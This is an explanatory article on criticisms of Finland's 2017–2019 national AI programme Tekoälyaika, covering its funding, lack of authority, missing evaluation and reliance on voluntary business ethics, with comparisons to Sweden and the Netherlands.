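# Criticisms of Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme (Tekoälyaika), 2017–2019

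## What was Tekoälyaika, and who has assessed it?

Tekoälyaika ("Age of AI") was Finland's first national programme on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment ran it from May 2017 to spring 2019, during the centre-right government of Prime Minister Juha Sipilä, to make Finland a leading country in applying AI. The programme centred on a steering group of business people, researchers and officials, which studied AI, wrote recommendations for companies and public authorities, and disbanded when the government's term ended. A handful of researchers have since criticised the programme, mainly for its lack of money and authority, its emphasis on business and its reliance on voluntary ethics.

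### Origins and aim

AI reached the Finnish government's agenda in the middle of a parliamentary term. The coalition's 2015 founding programme mentioned digitalisation sixteen times and never mentioned AI, according to *Comparison of AI policies and programmes in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden* (2023), a white paper by VTT, TNO and RISE, applied-research institutes from the three countries. In October 2016 the United States government declared AI an urgent priority. Sofia Tuovinen's master's thesis at the University of Lapland, *Tekoälypolitiikka vallan kenttänä* (2025), treats that announcement as the start of a contest between states for leadership in AI. Finland entered the contest on 18 May 2017, when Mika Lintilä, the minister of economic affairs, stated the goal and appointed the steering group, with Pekka Ala-Pietilä of the packaging company Huhtamäki as chair.

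The goal emphasises the application of AI. The steering group explained why in *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the interim report that the ministry published on 23 October 2017. The group argued that economic growth comes from more work, new investment and the ability of companies and public bodies to use new technology. It credited that ability with up to two-thirds of growth. It cited a comparison of eleven developed countries in which Finland ranked second, after the United States, for the growth that AI could bring. It also listed limited resources and a small home market among Finland's weaknesses. On this reasoning, a small country had more to gain from using AI in its factories, hospitals and offices than from competing with American and Chinese developers to invent it.

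Three questions guided the work, according to *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), the programme's final report, also from the ministry:

1. How can Finland use AI to safeguard economic growth and the competitiveness of business?
2. How can the public sector use AI in its own operations, and so produce good public services efficiently?
3. How can the structures of society adjust to the changes AI brings, so that Finland remains a well-functioning society that provides for its citizens' wellbeing?

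The wording of the programme's aims changed over time. In 2017 the steering group worked from four questions, including how data-driven businesses could benefit from reusing public-sector information. When VTT, RISE and TNO summarised the programme in 2023, they kept the reuse of public data as one of three priorities but left out better public services. Anyone judging the programme by its own aims has to choose which version to use.

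### The eleven key actions

The steering group organised its advice under "key actions", broad headings with more specific proposals beneath them. It published eight in October 2017 and left several questions open, including the future of work, ethics and security. A sub-group reported on the future of work in June 2018, a separate ethics group began in spring 2018, and the programme's network of experts discussed security. These efforts led to three more key actions, numbers 9 to 11 in the table.

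| No. | Key action | One measure under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhance business competitiveness through the use of AI | Company-led "ecosystems", networks of firms and partners that apply AI together |
| 2 | Use data effectively in all sectors | MyData, which lets citizens make use of the data that others hold about them |
| 3 | Ensure that AI can be adopted more quickly and easily | An accelerator to help companies turn AI experiments into working systems |
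| 4 | Ensure top-level expertise and attract top experts | A centre of excellence and a master's degree in AI |
| 5 | Make bold decisions and investments | Research and innovation funding that supports renewal |
| 6 | Build the world's best public services | Aurora, a digital assistant for citizens |
| 7 | Establish new models for collaboration | New public–private partnerships |
| 8 | Make Finland a forerunner in the age of AI | A leading part in drawing up a European AI agenda |
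| 9 | Prepare for AI to change the nature of work | The 2018 report on the economy, employment, skills and ethics |
| 10 | Steer AI development in a trust-based, human-centred direction | The ethics challenge, an invitation to companies to write their own AI ethics principles |
| 11 | Prepare for security challenges | Promotion of digital security skills and business |

Some of these proposals were soon put into practice, such as the accelerator, which opened in August 2018. But the list of "actions taken" in the ministry's final report is a poor guide to what the programme itself achieved. The steering group said it had included projects already under way independently of the programme, to give an overall picture of AI in Finland.

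### How a programme of this kind works

In Finland, a national technology programme is closer to a commission of inquiry than to a funding scheme. VTT, RISE and TNO describe a system with four levels. The cabinet's programme for the parliamentary term is at the top, followed by national programmes such as Tekoälyaika. The third level consists of the agencies that fund research and development, chiefly Business Finland for companies and the Academy of Finland for basic research. The fourth consists of the companies, authorities, universities and research institutes that build and use AI. A steering group on the second level can advise all the other levels. Tekoälyaika's steering group had no budget beyond its running costs and no power to give orders.

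The procedure is much the same each time. The minister appoints a working group and invites a well-known industry leader to chair it. The group has some freedom to set its own goals within a broad assignment. It divides into sub-groups, supported by a small secretariat, and produces an interim report with an analysis of the situation, a vision and first recommendations. The final report concentrates on what others should do. Tekoälyaika had four sub-groups, which covered expertise and innovation, data and the platform economy, the transformation of society and work, and ethics. An existing government group on digitalisation contributed the material on public services. More than a hundred experts took part in the sub-groups. Ala-Pietilä and his deputy, Ilona Lundström of the ministry, called the arrangement a "network of networks".

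The effect is supposed to come later, when others take up the recommendations and decision makers pay more attention to the subject. Tekoälyaika's steering group published its final report in Finnish on 14 March 2019 and in English on 12 June. The group proposed measures for the following twelve months and left the next stage to the incoming government and the network it had built. An election that spring brought in a coalition of the left, the Greens and the Centre, first under Antti Rinne and then under Sanna Marin. Lintilä was the minister responsible for AI in that government too.

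The second national programme, AI 4.0, began in November 2020 under Jussi Herlin of the lift manufacturer Kone and ran until 2022. Its task was to speed up the use of AI and other digital technologies in industry, especially in smaller companies, alongside the green transition. Its steering group wrote in *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2021), another ministry report, that it was building on Tekoälyaika's results and that most of the earlier recommendations were still relevant.

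Two other schemes are easy to confuse with Tekoälyaika. AI for Business (2018–2021) was a Business Finland programme that gave grants to companies and research partners. AuroraAI (2020–2022) was a Ministry of Finance programme that tried to turn the idea of the Aurora assistant into a working network of public services. Tekoälyaika gave both programmes political backing but did not run them.

### Who has assessed it

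Nobody has officially evaluated Tekoälyaika. VTT, RISE and TNO found assessments of the Business Finland and Academy of Finland funding programmes, but no assessments of the national AI programmes. The evidence comes from people who took part in the programme and researchers who have read its documents.

The earliest criticism from inside the programme is in the ministry's final report, where the steering group and its secretariat listed "lessons learned", some of them frank, under each key action. On business competitiveness, they wrote that companies had less trouble getting technology than understanding what AI could do for their business and finding specialists, and that procurement law limited joint development with public bodies. These lessons attribute the difficulties to companies and the law rather than the programme's design, as one would expect when a group reports on its own work.

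The 2023 white paper (hereafter "the VTT comparison") is the only one of these assessments that examines what the national programmes changed. It uses public documents, international rankings, investment figures and semi-structured interviews with six people, and relies on the interviews for its deeper findings. Four of the six had contributed to Tekoälyaika: Heikki Mannila, a former director general of the Academy of Finland; Tero Ojanperä, founder of the AI consultancy Silo.AI; Rasmus Roiha, who heads the Finnish Software and e-Business Association; and Samuli Savo of the forest company Stora Enso. Petri Myllymäki, a professor of AI at the University of Helsinki, had worked on AI 4.0, and Outi Keski-Äijö had managed AI for Business. The six included no ministry official and nobody from a trade union or civil-society organisation. The paper also merges similar statements and attributes none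 to a named person, so a reader cannot tell how many interviewees supported a given finding.

VTT had close ties to the programme. Heikki Ailisto, the research professor who edited the comparison, had helped interview nine international experts for the programme's final report and compile the chapter based on their views. VTT's head, Antti Vasara, sat on the steering group, and another VTT employee served in its secretariat. The Swedish and Dutch co-authors make the work somewhat more independent, as does the comparison with their own countries. Burden, Stenberg and colleagues (2023) continue that comparison in *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes*, the companion report on Sweden.

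People who helped to shape a programme have little reason to criticise it, so the VTT comparison's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. Even the criticisms call for some care, since a participant may find it easier to blame missing resources than a weak recommendation. Favourable remarks about particular schemes call for more care. The comparison is positive about the accelerator, which Ojanperä's company ran, and about the funding programme that Keski-Äijö had managed and whose closing report she co-wrote. It also calls for more spending on applied research, which would benefit institutes like VTT.

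Siina Raskulla, a university teacher in administrative science at Tampere University, examined the programme in *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet* (2019) ("The ethical dimensions of Finland's AI programme 2017–2019"). The article appeared in the discussion section of the political science journal *Politiikka* within months of the programme's end. She read the ministry's three main reports and related government papers, and placed the final report on four scales: human-centred or economy-centred, social or liberal, holistic or atomistic, and global or local. For comparison, she used documents from the European Commission and its expert group, a United Nations panel and the engineering association IEEE.

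Raskulla gives page references throughout, which makes her reading easy to check, but she used her own judgement to place the programme on each scale. She assumed that the final report contained the ethical choices reached during the process, so her evidence does not cover anything officials or companies did that was not recorded there. The steering group could not have measured its text against the finished versions of the two documents she used as yardsticks, because the European expert group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019 and the UN panel its report on 10 June, both after the Finnish final report. Her article is good evidence of what the steering group emphasised and left out, but it cannot show how the programme affected Finnish companies or public services.

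Other academic work covers Tekoälyaika as one case among several. Dexe and Franke's *Nordic lights?* (2020), the main Nordic comparison on ethics, analysed eight official AI policy documents from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden against five ethical principles. Tuovinen used methods from the philosopher Michel Foucault to examine how the Sipilä and Marin governments' documents portray AI. She names several earlier studies of the strategies, on topics such as their ethical framework and their view of human beings, but finds that scholars of politics and administration have hardly studied the field.

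*Suomeen tarvitaan koordinoitu, vastuullisuutta korostava tekoälypolitiikka* ("Finland needs a coordinated AI policy that stresses responsibility") is a policy brief from ETAIROS, a publicly funded research project on ethical AI in government. The brief draws on interviews with public and private decision makers. It addresses Finnish AI policy as a whole, of which Tekoälyaika was one part, and wrongly dates the programme's launch to 2018. VTT belonged to the ETAIROS consortium, so any agreement between the brief and the VTT comparison is not fully independent evidence.

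The sharpest published criticism concerns AuroraAI, which grew out of a Tekoälyaika recommendation but was run by another ministry. Aaro Tupasela wrote *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* as a member of that programme's ethics board, with access to its internal presentations and meetings. His evidence is about how the recommendation was carried out, so it bears only indirectly on Tekoälyaika.

Official and journalistic accounts contribute less. The European Commission's country report on Finland, in *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists the programme's measures without judging them. The Nordic Labour Journal's article *Finland wants to teach the world more about AI* repeats Lintilä's ambitions and praises a free online AI course from the University of Helsinki. The newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* published a highly critical article that quoted members of an ethics group, but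 that article was again about AuroraAI.

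## Did it have the money and authority it needed, and could its success be measured?

Tekoälyaika had a budget only for its running costs and no power over ministries, funding agencies or regulation. VTT, RISE and TNO see this as the main reason the programme had so little direct effect. The criticism fits the programme but applies less to Finnish AI policy as a whole, because other bodies spent considerable sums on AI in the same years.

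### The money beside the programme

The largest sum came from Business Finland. Its AI for Business programme had authority to allocate EUR 100 million over four years, according to the 2019 final report from Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. During the first two years, it could also grant EUR 60 million in capital loans, which rank behind a company's other debts. These loans were meant for "Growth Engines", platform companies that each aimed to bring Finland more than a billion euros in business, exports or investment. In 2018, 115 projects received EUR 34 million in public funding, which made AI for Business the agency's biggest programme.

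Research received less. The Academy of Finland granted EUR 8.3 million for 2019–2022 to the Finnish Center for AI, a joint venture of Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT. The steering group called this "far from sufficient in international competition". The grant was seed money, and the group expected the centre's hosts and partners to raise the total to about EUR 250 million over eight years. By 2023 VTT, RISE and TNO reported an estimated total of EUR 360 million, including EUR 20 million from the Academy. Much of the rest comes from the partners themselves or from other funders, including Business Finland, so adding it to the other sums would count some money twice.

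The steering group admitted that Finnish investments were small on a world scale, fragmented, and hard to combine into long-term efforts with a strategic effect. Its list of 2018 spending supports this: EUR 6 million to help state agencies automate their work, EUR 4 million for research equipment, EUR 1 million to prepare AuroraAI, EUR 670,000 for five government studies, and EUR 3,000 to 5,000 for each of 21 small pilots. Early in 2019, one American investor, Technology Crossover Ventures, put EUR 175 million into the Helsinki software company RELEX Solutions, more than AI for Business could grant and lend in total.

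The state development company Vake might have added to the funding for AI. The ministry's final report describes it as ready to invest up to EUR 100 million a year in AI, four times the yearly budget of AI for Business, provided that it found suitable projects. But this was a planned maximum, and in 2020 Marin's government turned Vake into a climate fund, so the sum should not be counted as part of Finland's spending on AI.

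In the ministry's 2017 report, the steering group proposed a permanent increase of EUR 100 million in innovation funding from 2019, aimed in the short term at applying AI and at company-led ecosystems. AI for Business, at EUR 25 million a year, was a quarter of that amount, and the agency was already preparing the programme when the group made its request. In 2019 the group again called for substantial, long-term funding for AI research and innovation, and asked for Business Finland's capital funding for AI to become permanent, but gave no figure for either.

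### Was the funding modest?

Swedish and Dutch schemes allow a rough comparison. The private Wallenberg foundation has committed about EUR 500 million over 15 years to WASP, Sweden's main AI research programme. AiNed, the investment programme of a Dutch coalition of companies, researchers and public bodies, received EUR 204.5 million from a state growth fund for its first phase. The table divides each sum by the length of the scheme and by populations of about 5.5 million in Finland, 10.3 million in Sweden and 17.4 million in the Netherlands. The AiNed figure assumes a four-year phase, the same length as AI for Business, and would be lower if the phase were longer.

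| Scheme | Source of the money | Sum (EUR million) | Years | Euros per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Business, without loans | Finnish state | 100 | 4 | 4.5 |
| AI for Business, with all capital loans | Finnish state | 160 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Finnish Center for AI, Academy grant | Finnish state | 8.3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| WASP | Wallenberg foundation | 500 | 15 | 3.2 |
| AiNed, first phase | Dutch state | 204.5 | 4 (assumed) | 2.9 |

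On these figures, Finland's support for companies was not modest for a country of its size, but its grant to the Finnish Center for AI was, at less than an eighth of WASP's figure per inhabitant. The research comparison also depends on which grants are counted. In 2018 the Academy granted EUR 17.8 million to projects whose keywords or abstracts mentioned terms such as "machine learning", whether they developed AI or applied it. That comes to 3.2 euros per inhabitant, the same as WASP, although a fair comparison would also have to include Sweden's public research grants.

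The programmes also fund different things. WASP pays for academic research linked to the needs of Swedish export industries, AiNed mostly for applied projects, and AI for Business for company development, including platform businesses that may use little AI. Counting participants' contributions in kind would roughly double the Dutch figure. The Finnish figures are ceilings on what the agency could award, and actual spending may have been lower. A research group costs much the same in a small country as in a large one, so the total matters as well as the share per head. WASP's EUR 33 million a year exceeds the EUR 25 million of AI for Business, and its 15-year commitment lets universities plan further ahead than four years of funding would.

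Finland was not alone in having a national AI policy with no budget of its own, which weakens the criticism of its public funding. The Swedish government's 2018 AI policy statement was non-binding and came without resources. VTT, RISE and TNO judged Sweden's dedicated public funding for AI research and development less significant than Finland's. Sweden's innovation agency gave about EUR 9 million over five years to AI Sweden, a national hub for applying AI, and the government gave RISE about EUR 7 million over four years to help others adopt digital services.

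The interviewees in the VTT comparison also said that Tekoälyaika gave "impetus and justification" to AI for Business. This is plausible, since a minister's public goal makes it easier for an agency to defend a large programme. But the agency had begun its preparations by October 2017, before the steering group published any recommendations, so Tekoälyaika can hardly be credited with the existence of AI for Business, though it deserves some credit for the programme's size and standing.

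### Advice that nobody had to follow

The lack of authority did more damage than the lack of a budget, because many of the obstacles the steering group found lay in law and administration. In public healthcare, for example, a hospital that develops an AI tool with a company may have to put the finished product out to tender under procurement law, and may pay again for something it helped to create. The development work also takes doctors' time away from patients, and the health service measures their performance by time spent with patients. Hospitals often lack money for investment as well. The steering group described these problems in the ministry's final report and recommended a review of the Public Procurement Act, but only the government and parliament could change the law.

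As a result, according to VTT, RISE and TNO, nobody committed public administration and healthcare to compatible processes and tools for AI, required public buyers to consider innovative uses of it, or drew up regulation to encourage its use. Agencies started pilots and companies ran funded projects, but these remained isolated from one another. The white paper attributes this to the programmes' format. Their recommendations were general, no particular body had the duty and resources to carry them out, nobody followed them up, and each new government started again.

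The programme's documents support most of this diagnosis. The headings of the key actions are general. For example, "Make Finland a forerunner in the age of artificial intelligence" specifies no task for any official. Some of the proposals under these headings were more exact. For the accelerator, the ministry's 2017 report specified 10 to 15 companies that would contribute data and money, two or three research partners, an independent facilitator and a launch in early 2018. The accelerator opened in August 2018. The 2017 report also lists "actors" under each measure, so it is not quite true that the steering group assigned its proposals to nobody. But the lists include entries as broad as "Companies", "Universities" and "All ministries", and being listed did not mean that a body had agreed to do anything.

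In 2017 the steering group proposed a team of leading experts directly under the prime minister, with "the necessary powers" and adequate resources, to spur on the ministries. Two years later it reported on a much weaker body, an Ecosystem Forum under the prime minister's state secretary, which had brought officials, companies and researchers together about a dozen times to discuss obstacles to digitalisation. By then the group was also defending loose organisation as a merit. It warned against trying to "overcontrol" the parts of a network and argued that the programme could hardly have started so many measures in any other way. This is a fair defence of how the programme mobilised volunteers, but it does not apply to tasks that volunteers cannot do, such as amending a law or making hospital systems compatible.

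Another criticism in the VTT comparison is that programme teams spend too long on analysis and may publish outdated results. This applies less to Tekoälyaika, whose steering group produced its first eight key actions five months after it was appointed.

The criticism that each government started afresh is stronger. About twenty months passed between Tekoälyaika's Finnish-language final report and the launch of AI 4.0, which had a new steering group and a narrower aim. In its final report, which Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published in December 2022, the new group named four earlier reports as particularly important to its work. Tekoälyaika's was not among them. Some people worked on both programmes, including Samuli Savo of Stora Enso, who led a sub-group in each, so experience could carry over, but no plan or obligation did.

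An earlier report also suggests that Tekoälyaika had not produced a national policy for research and development. *Tekoälyn kokonaiskuva ja kansallinen osaamiskartoitus* ("The overall view of AI and a national survey of competence"; Ailisto, Neuvonen et al., 2019) was submitted to the Prime Minister's Office in January 2019, when the programme had only months left. Its first recommendation was that Finland create a clear national strategy for research, development and innovation. Ailisto also edited the VTT comparison, which partly explains why the two works agree.

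However, the VTT comparison credits the programme with putting AI on the agenda of decision makers in business and government. The interviewees thought the programme had probably speeded up the use of AI "to some extent", except in academic research, where AI was already a strong trend by 2017 and the programme was following it. Most of the interviewees had contributed to Tekoälyaika, and the white paper does not measure attention to AI before and after the programme. The claim is still credible, because a steering group of prominent business people can raise awareness without money or power. How much the group achieved is unclear, because consultancies, foreign governments and the technology companies were all promoting AI at the same time.

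### What would have counted as success?

The goal of becoming a "leading country" in applying AI did not specify who would measure Finland's position, how, or from what starting point. The vision in the ministry's 2017 report was that AI would be "an active part of every Finn's daily life" within five years, but the report gives no indicator for this and no figure for 2017. It also quotes forecasts from the consultancy McKinsey, in which active use of AI would raise GDP per person by 3% a year until 2030, while a passive course would raise GDP by 0.8% a year. These scenarios were meant to show what was at stake, and the steering group did not adopt them as targets. The report's closing vision, for 2025, is also mostly descriptive, with companies of all sizes investing in digital skills and every leader understanding what AI means for the business.

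An AI index that the programme helped to develop could have shown whether Finnish companies were applying more AI, if it had been repeated every year with a representative sample. It rates a company on matters such as data, skills and the role of AI in its products, and VTT hosted a free online version. The developers tested the index on nine companies known for their digital progress, among them Nokia, Kone and Cargotec, and acknowledged that these did not represent Finnish business.

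The survey by Ailisto and colleagues could have provided another baseline. It ranked Finland 17th in the world for the quality of its AI research, between South Korea and Austria, with about 0.5% of the world's AI publications. But this ranking covered only research, while Tekoälyaika's goal was to get AI applied. The survey also found that companies in Finland, as elsewhere, did not yet use AI very widely.

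Without an agreed measure, VTT, RISE and TNO turned to international indexes, which give very different answers.

| Index | What it compares | Finland | Sweden | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy and Society Index | Digitalisation in EU countries | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2021 | Governments' readiness to use AI in public services | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| AI Vibrancy, per inhabitant | Research, patents, investment and skills in 29 countries | 8 | 14 | 12 |
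| Global AI Index | 143 indicators, from talent to government strategy | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| AI Vibrancy, absolute | As above, without adjusting for population | 20 | 14 | 12 |

Depending on the row of the table, Finland ranks first or twentieth, and ahead of or behind the two neighbouring countries listed. The changes over time are also hard to interpret. A supporter of the programme might cite Finland's rise from 10th to 5th in government readiness between 2017 and 2019, while a critic might cite its rank in absolute AI vibrancy, which rose from 22nd to 16th over the same years but had fallen back to 20th by 2021. According to the white paper, the results show a stable position that took effort to hold because other countries were also investing.

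None of these rankings separately measures the use of AI in companies and public services, which was the programme's aim. The Global AI Index includes government strategy in its score, so a country can improve its score by adopting a strategy before anyone there has applied AI.

AI 4.0 shows that a steering group could set more definite targets. Its final report proposed moving Finland from 7th place into the top three of an index of talent competitiveness, and keeping it at least third in the EU's indicator of AI use in companies. It also proposed increasing public and private spending on research and development in key technologies by an average of 30% a year. At that rate, spending would grow about eightfold by 2030, the year of the programme's vision. These targets may not be realistic, but a later government can check whether Finland has met them.

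### Results with numbers attached

Exports by companies in the AI for Business programme grew 2.5-fold to EUR 280 million by the end of 2020, according to Business Finland's own results, which VTT, RISE and TNO repeat. That implies exports of about EUR 112 million at the start. The programme's total volume, including what companies and research partners paid themselves, was EUR 235 million across 347 projects.

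The funding may not have caused the growth. AI for Business was meant for companies already aiming at growth and exports, which may well have expanded without a grant. Demand for AI was also rising everywhere. To isolate the effect of the funding, an evaluator would need to compare the recipients with similar companies that received none, such as those that narrowly missed out on a grant. The VTT comparison reports no such test. It also describes the growth as that of participating companies in one place and of "Finnish AI companies", a different group, in another.

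A free online course, Elements of AI, came closer to having a verifiable goal. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor set out to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. According to the ministry's final report, more than 100,000 people took the course within a few months. That total does not prove that the organisers reached their target, because it includes learners abroad and people who started but did not finish. A count of the Finns who completed the course would settle the question. However, the goal was the organisers' own rather than the steering group's, and it concerned how many people learned about AI, not how many went on to apply it.

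### The missing evaluation

The steering group's proposed measures for the twelve months after the programme included a monitoring group with members from the public and private sectors, either separate or as part of a wider forum on digital business. The group would have followed progress towards the objectives, learned from experience and adjusted. Progress would have been hard to judge because the main objective had no measure, but the group could at least have recorded which recommendations had been carried out.

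Nearly four years later, in February 2023, Tekoälyaika had still not been evaluated, and VTT, RISE and TNO found that Finland had no systematic method for following up its national programmes. Schemes with their own funding were better evaluated. Experts appointed by the Academy of Finland reviewed the Finnish Center for AI in 2021, and the centre met its targets for publications, project volume and work with companies but fell short on patents and start-ups. In Sweden, agencies ran the public AI initiatives within their existing mandates and budgets, so the usual audits and evaluations applied. In Finland, no agency had to account for Tekoälyaika's results once its steering group disbanded. In 2022, AI 4.0's steering group tried to address this by proposing a high-level roundtable to carry its action plan forward, but this again depended on whether the next government was willing to set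 one up.

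## Did it put business first and leave ethics to goodwill?

Tekoälyaika's steering group could not force anyone to follow its advice, and it hardly tried to on ethics. It asked companies to write their own principles and industries to supervise themselves. The fullest criticism of this approach is Raskulla's 2019 article on the programme's ethics. She argues that the programme put the economy first, treated citizens as customers and let the state stand aside. The programme's own final report largely supports her first claim, partly supports the second and offers less support for the third.

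### Raskulla's four scales

Sipilä's government came to office with an economic programme built on enterprise, employment and competitiveness. The AI programme's first eight key actions had the same priorities, and ethics became a key action only later. Raskulla therefore asks what place ethics had in a programme that began with growth, and which would give way if the two conflicted.

Her four scales are a way of answering this. Neither end of a scale is simply right. She notes that a programme near the middle may even have the sounder ethical basis, because it is more likely to allow for the different values in a society.

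| Scale | What the two ends mean | Where Raskulla places the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred or economy-centred | The economy as one part of society, or growth as the main aim | Economy-centred |
| Social or liberal | Equality, solidarity and social rights, or individual rights such as privacy | Liberal |
| Holistic or atomistic | People as whole persons with needs and rights, or as separate economic actors | Atomistic |
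| Global or local | The world's shared problems, or national interests | Local, or "inward-looking" |

She compares the programme with three international documents. The European Commission's expert group based its ethics guidelines on fundamental rights and paid special attention to children, disabled people and unequal relationships, such as those between employers and workers. The United Nations panel on digital cooperation also started from human rights, and wanted companies to assess how their activities affect those rights. In a 2017 report on ethical design, IEEE proposed measuring wellbeing by psychological, social and environmental indicators as well as economic ones.

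Raskulla finds Tekoälyaika very economy-centred compared with the UN panel's and IEEE's documents. But she also finds it in line with the European Commission's 2018 AI programme, which stressed global competition too. This weakens the contrast with the UN panel and IEEE. An economics ministry had asked the steering group how to make Finland a leader in applying AI, whereas the UN panel and IEEE were not responsible for a national economy. Some of the difference between the documents comes from these different tasks.

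The European guidelines are a fairer comparison, because Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired both the steering group and the Commission's expert group. The programme also held a workshop on a draft of the guidelines in Helsinki in January 2019. In the ministry's final report, the steering group called the draft an excellent basis for national application. The group may have seen little need to write a second list of rights, which would partly explain why the Finnish text contains so few.

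### Customers, growth and the state

Raskulla's best-known claim is that "human-centred" in the programme comes to mean "customer-centred". She argues that most of the recommendations concern business opportunities, even where the subject is welfare services, and that citizens appear mainly as workers, entrepreneurs and customers. The programme's motto was that AI is the new electricity, but to Raskulla it looked more like "the new Nokia". Privacy gets more attention than other rights, in her account, because people who trust a system are more willing to let others use their data. The programme leaves open whether everyone would have equal access to the new services, and offers nothing concrete for people who cannot act as informed, independent users.

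Her evidence does not fully support her claim that the programme equated citizens with customers. To link human-centred services to customer orientation, she cites the Ministry of Finance's plan for AuroraAI, a different programme. The AI programme's own final report only partly supports her claim. In its vision for 2025, citizens influence the services they get by choosing what information to disclose, much as customers exercise power through their choices. But the steering group also wrote that individuals "are not passive consumers of technology" and that their part in public debate would have a real effect. It admitted that experts dominated the debate on AI ethics and that civil society should have a larger share in it, but did not say who would make this happen, when, or with what funding.

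The same gap underlies Raskulla's second claim, that the ethical measures are more abstract than the economic ones. Recommendations such as "involve citizens" and "increase interdisciplinary long-term research" have no sum or deadline, whereas the steering group named a sum and a starting year when it requested more innovation funding. The difference is one of degree, because several economic headings are just as vague, and two ethical proposals, the ethics challenge and a national ethics council, are fairly specific.

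The way the steering group justified ethics is better evidence that the programme put business first. The group wrote that "AI ethics generates economic growth" by making the business environment more predictable and opening new markets. It argued that companies hold back from using AI when they are unsure how laws and principles apply to it. With clear rules, companies lose that doubt, citizens come to trust the technology, and companies can sell trustworthy products abroad. This argument is reasonable as long as what is ethical is also profitable, but it gives no guidance for a profitable use of AI that harms people, which is the case Raskulla asked about. The proposed ethics council would have had the same difficulty, since its main task was to promote AI in ways that both strengthened Finland's competitiveness and respected human rights.

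Raskulla is more cautious about the role of the state, saying only that the programme can be criticised "to some extent" for letting public authorities stand aside. In her reading, the state was to fund innovation, arrange cooperation and write encouraging regulation, without trying to direct which kinds of AI companies developed. She adds that the remit of one ministry should not determine a country's future with AI.

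One recommendation in the ministry's final report counts against this reading. Under the key action on work, the steering group wanted innovation funding to go increasingly to new kinds of production that create jobs rather than to faster automation, which would have steered AI development towards a social goal. The group also wanted the next government to make one ministry responsible for analysing the ethical effects of AI, and to consider whether the reuse of data needed new regulation. The programme gave the state a part in shaping AI, but mostly through money and advice rather than prohibitions.

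### Who sat at the table

Six of the ten people on the steering group came from business, including the investor Ilkka Kivimäki and representatives of the car manufacturer Valmet Automotive and the games company Zynga. The other four were two officials, a professor and the head of VTT. No member represented a trade union, a municipality or a civil-society organisation. Company executives also chaired the sub-groups on data and on expertise, and Meeri Haataja of the company Saidot headed the ethics sub-group.

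Interviewees told VTT, RISE and TNO that the composition of the Finnish AI programme's teams was "somewhat arbitrary" and that members were often drawn from an "inner circle". This criticism deserves some weight because it came from insiders, and the membership lists give it some support. Merja Fischer of Leadership Akatemia and Samuel Kaski of Aalto University each sat on the steering group and on two of the four sub-groups.

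More than a hundred experts took part, as the programme's defenders usually reply, but most of the places outside the steering group also went to companies, universities and public agencies. The exception was the sub-group on work, which included all three of Finland's trade-union confederations, alongside employers' organisations, economists and a member of parliament. It looked closely at who might lose from AI. It estimated that only about 9% of Finnish jobs consisted of routine tasks that were easy to automate, against about 30% in Germany, but warned that some occupations, such as shop cashiers, could shrink quickly.

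The sub-group's boldest idea was a right to an average of one week of study a year, with the employer paying the salary. The ministry's final report mentions this in the running text but not among its recommendations, which instead propose to "explore" a learning voucher for every Finn of working age. Still, the programme took retraining seriously, and calling it purely a business programme ignores this work. The lists of the four sub-groups include no consumer, patient or human-rights organisation, though the ethics sub-group did include a philosopher from the University of Helsinki and a member of the Turku AI Society.

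VTT, RISE and TNO contrast this with the Netherlands, where the national AI coalition favours what it calls a "quadruple helix" of government, research, industry and civil society. The coalition's investment programme also pays for laboratories that study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the Dutch coalition itself began as an informal group of industry representatives and research institutions, and one of the white paper's Dutch authors, Frans van Ette, had led its working group on data sharing. The Netherlands did not avoid harmful uses of AI either. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for predicting welfare fraud, because it breached the right to private life under a binding human-rights convention.

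### How the voluntary approach worked

The ethics sub-group launched its challenge in October 2018. The sub-group wanted to end what it saw as an unproductive confrontation between ethics and innovation, and to put responsibility for AI on the agenda of every company that developed or used it. The programme published materials to help companies draft their principles. By March 2019 more than 66 organisations had joined, from large companies such as Neste and Wärtsilä to small consultancies. Some were public bodies, including the tax administration, the social insurance institution Kela and the city of Espoo.

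The programme surveyed the participants a little over three months after the launch. All the companies that replied said they had started to create principles, and many planned to apply them outside Finland too. In the ministry's final report, the steering group concluded from this that the challenge had affected international operations. The survey does not support this conclusion, because the group gave no response rate and companies that had done nothing had less reason to reply. The replies also described early steps and plans rather than effects. Nobody checked whether any company had changed, delayed or dropped an AI system as a result of the challenge.

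The participants were also volunteers and probably more interested in ethics than the average company. At least five of the ten people in the ethics sub-group, including its chair, worked for organisations that accepted the challenge. Their ability to recruit by example helped get the challenge started, but the overlap makes the number of participants a weak sign of wider support.

The steering group wanted industry associations to promote and supervise self-regulation in the next stage. An association depends on its members for income, so it has little incentive to expose one of them, and the group proposed no penalties. The group's proposed national council on the ethics of technology might have brought in outside views by coordinating experts from several disciplines, but its task was to advise and promote, with no power to investigate companies. The ETAIROS policy brief later named two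 bodies that Finland had set up to coordinate its work on AI: an expert group on AI research at the Ministry of Finance and AuroraAI's ethics group. Neither was a national ethics council, and the brief found that Finnish coordination lacked an overall approach compared with other countries.

There was nevertheless a good case for soft rules in 2018 and 2019. No country had much experience of regulating AI specifically, and even the European expert group's guidelines were voluntary. The steering group argued that nobody could fully predict the technology and that companies would have to learn by doing. Many firms, often in different countries, contribute to a single AI service, so common practices could help where no one organisation controlled the whole service. Companies could also start work on their principles without waiting years for legislation. These reasons support starting with soft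 rules, but they do not justify relying on them where people cannot choose whether to be subject to a system, as with decisions by public authorities.

Raskulla pointed to that gap. Finnish authorities were already using automated systems for official decisions, but no law regulated the practice, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 2003 did not fully suit it. Political attention was also shifting. VTT, RISE and TNO counted eight mentions of AI in the programme of the government that took office in 2019, six of which concerned threats, ethics and the need to regulate. According to the white paper, policy changed less in practice than these mentions suggest.

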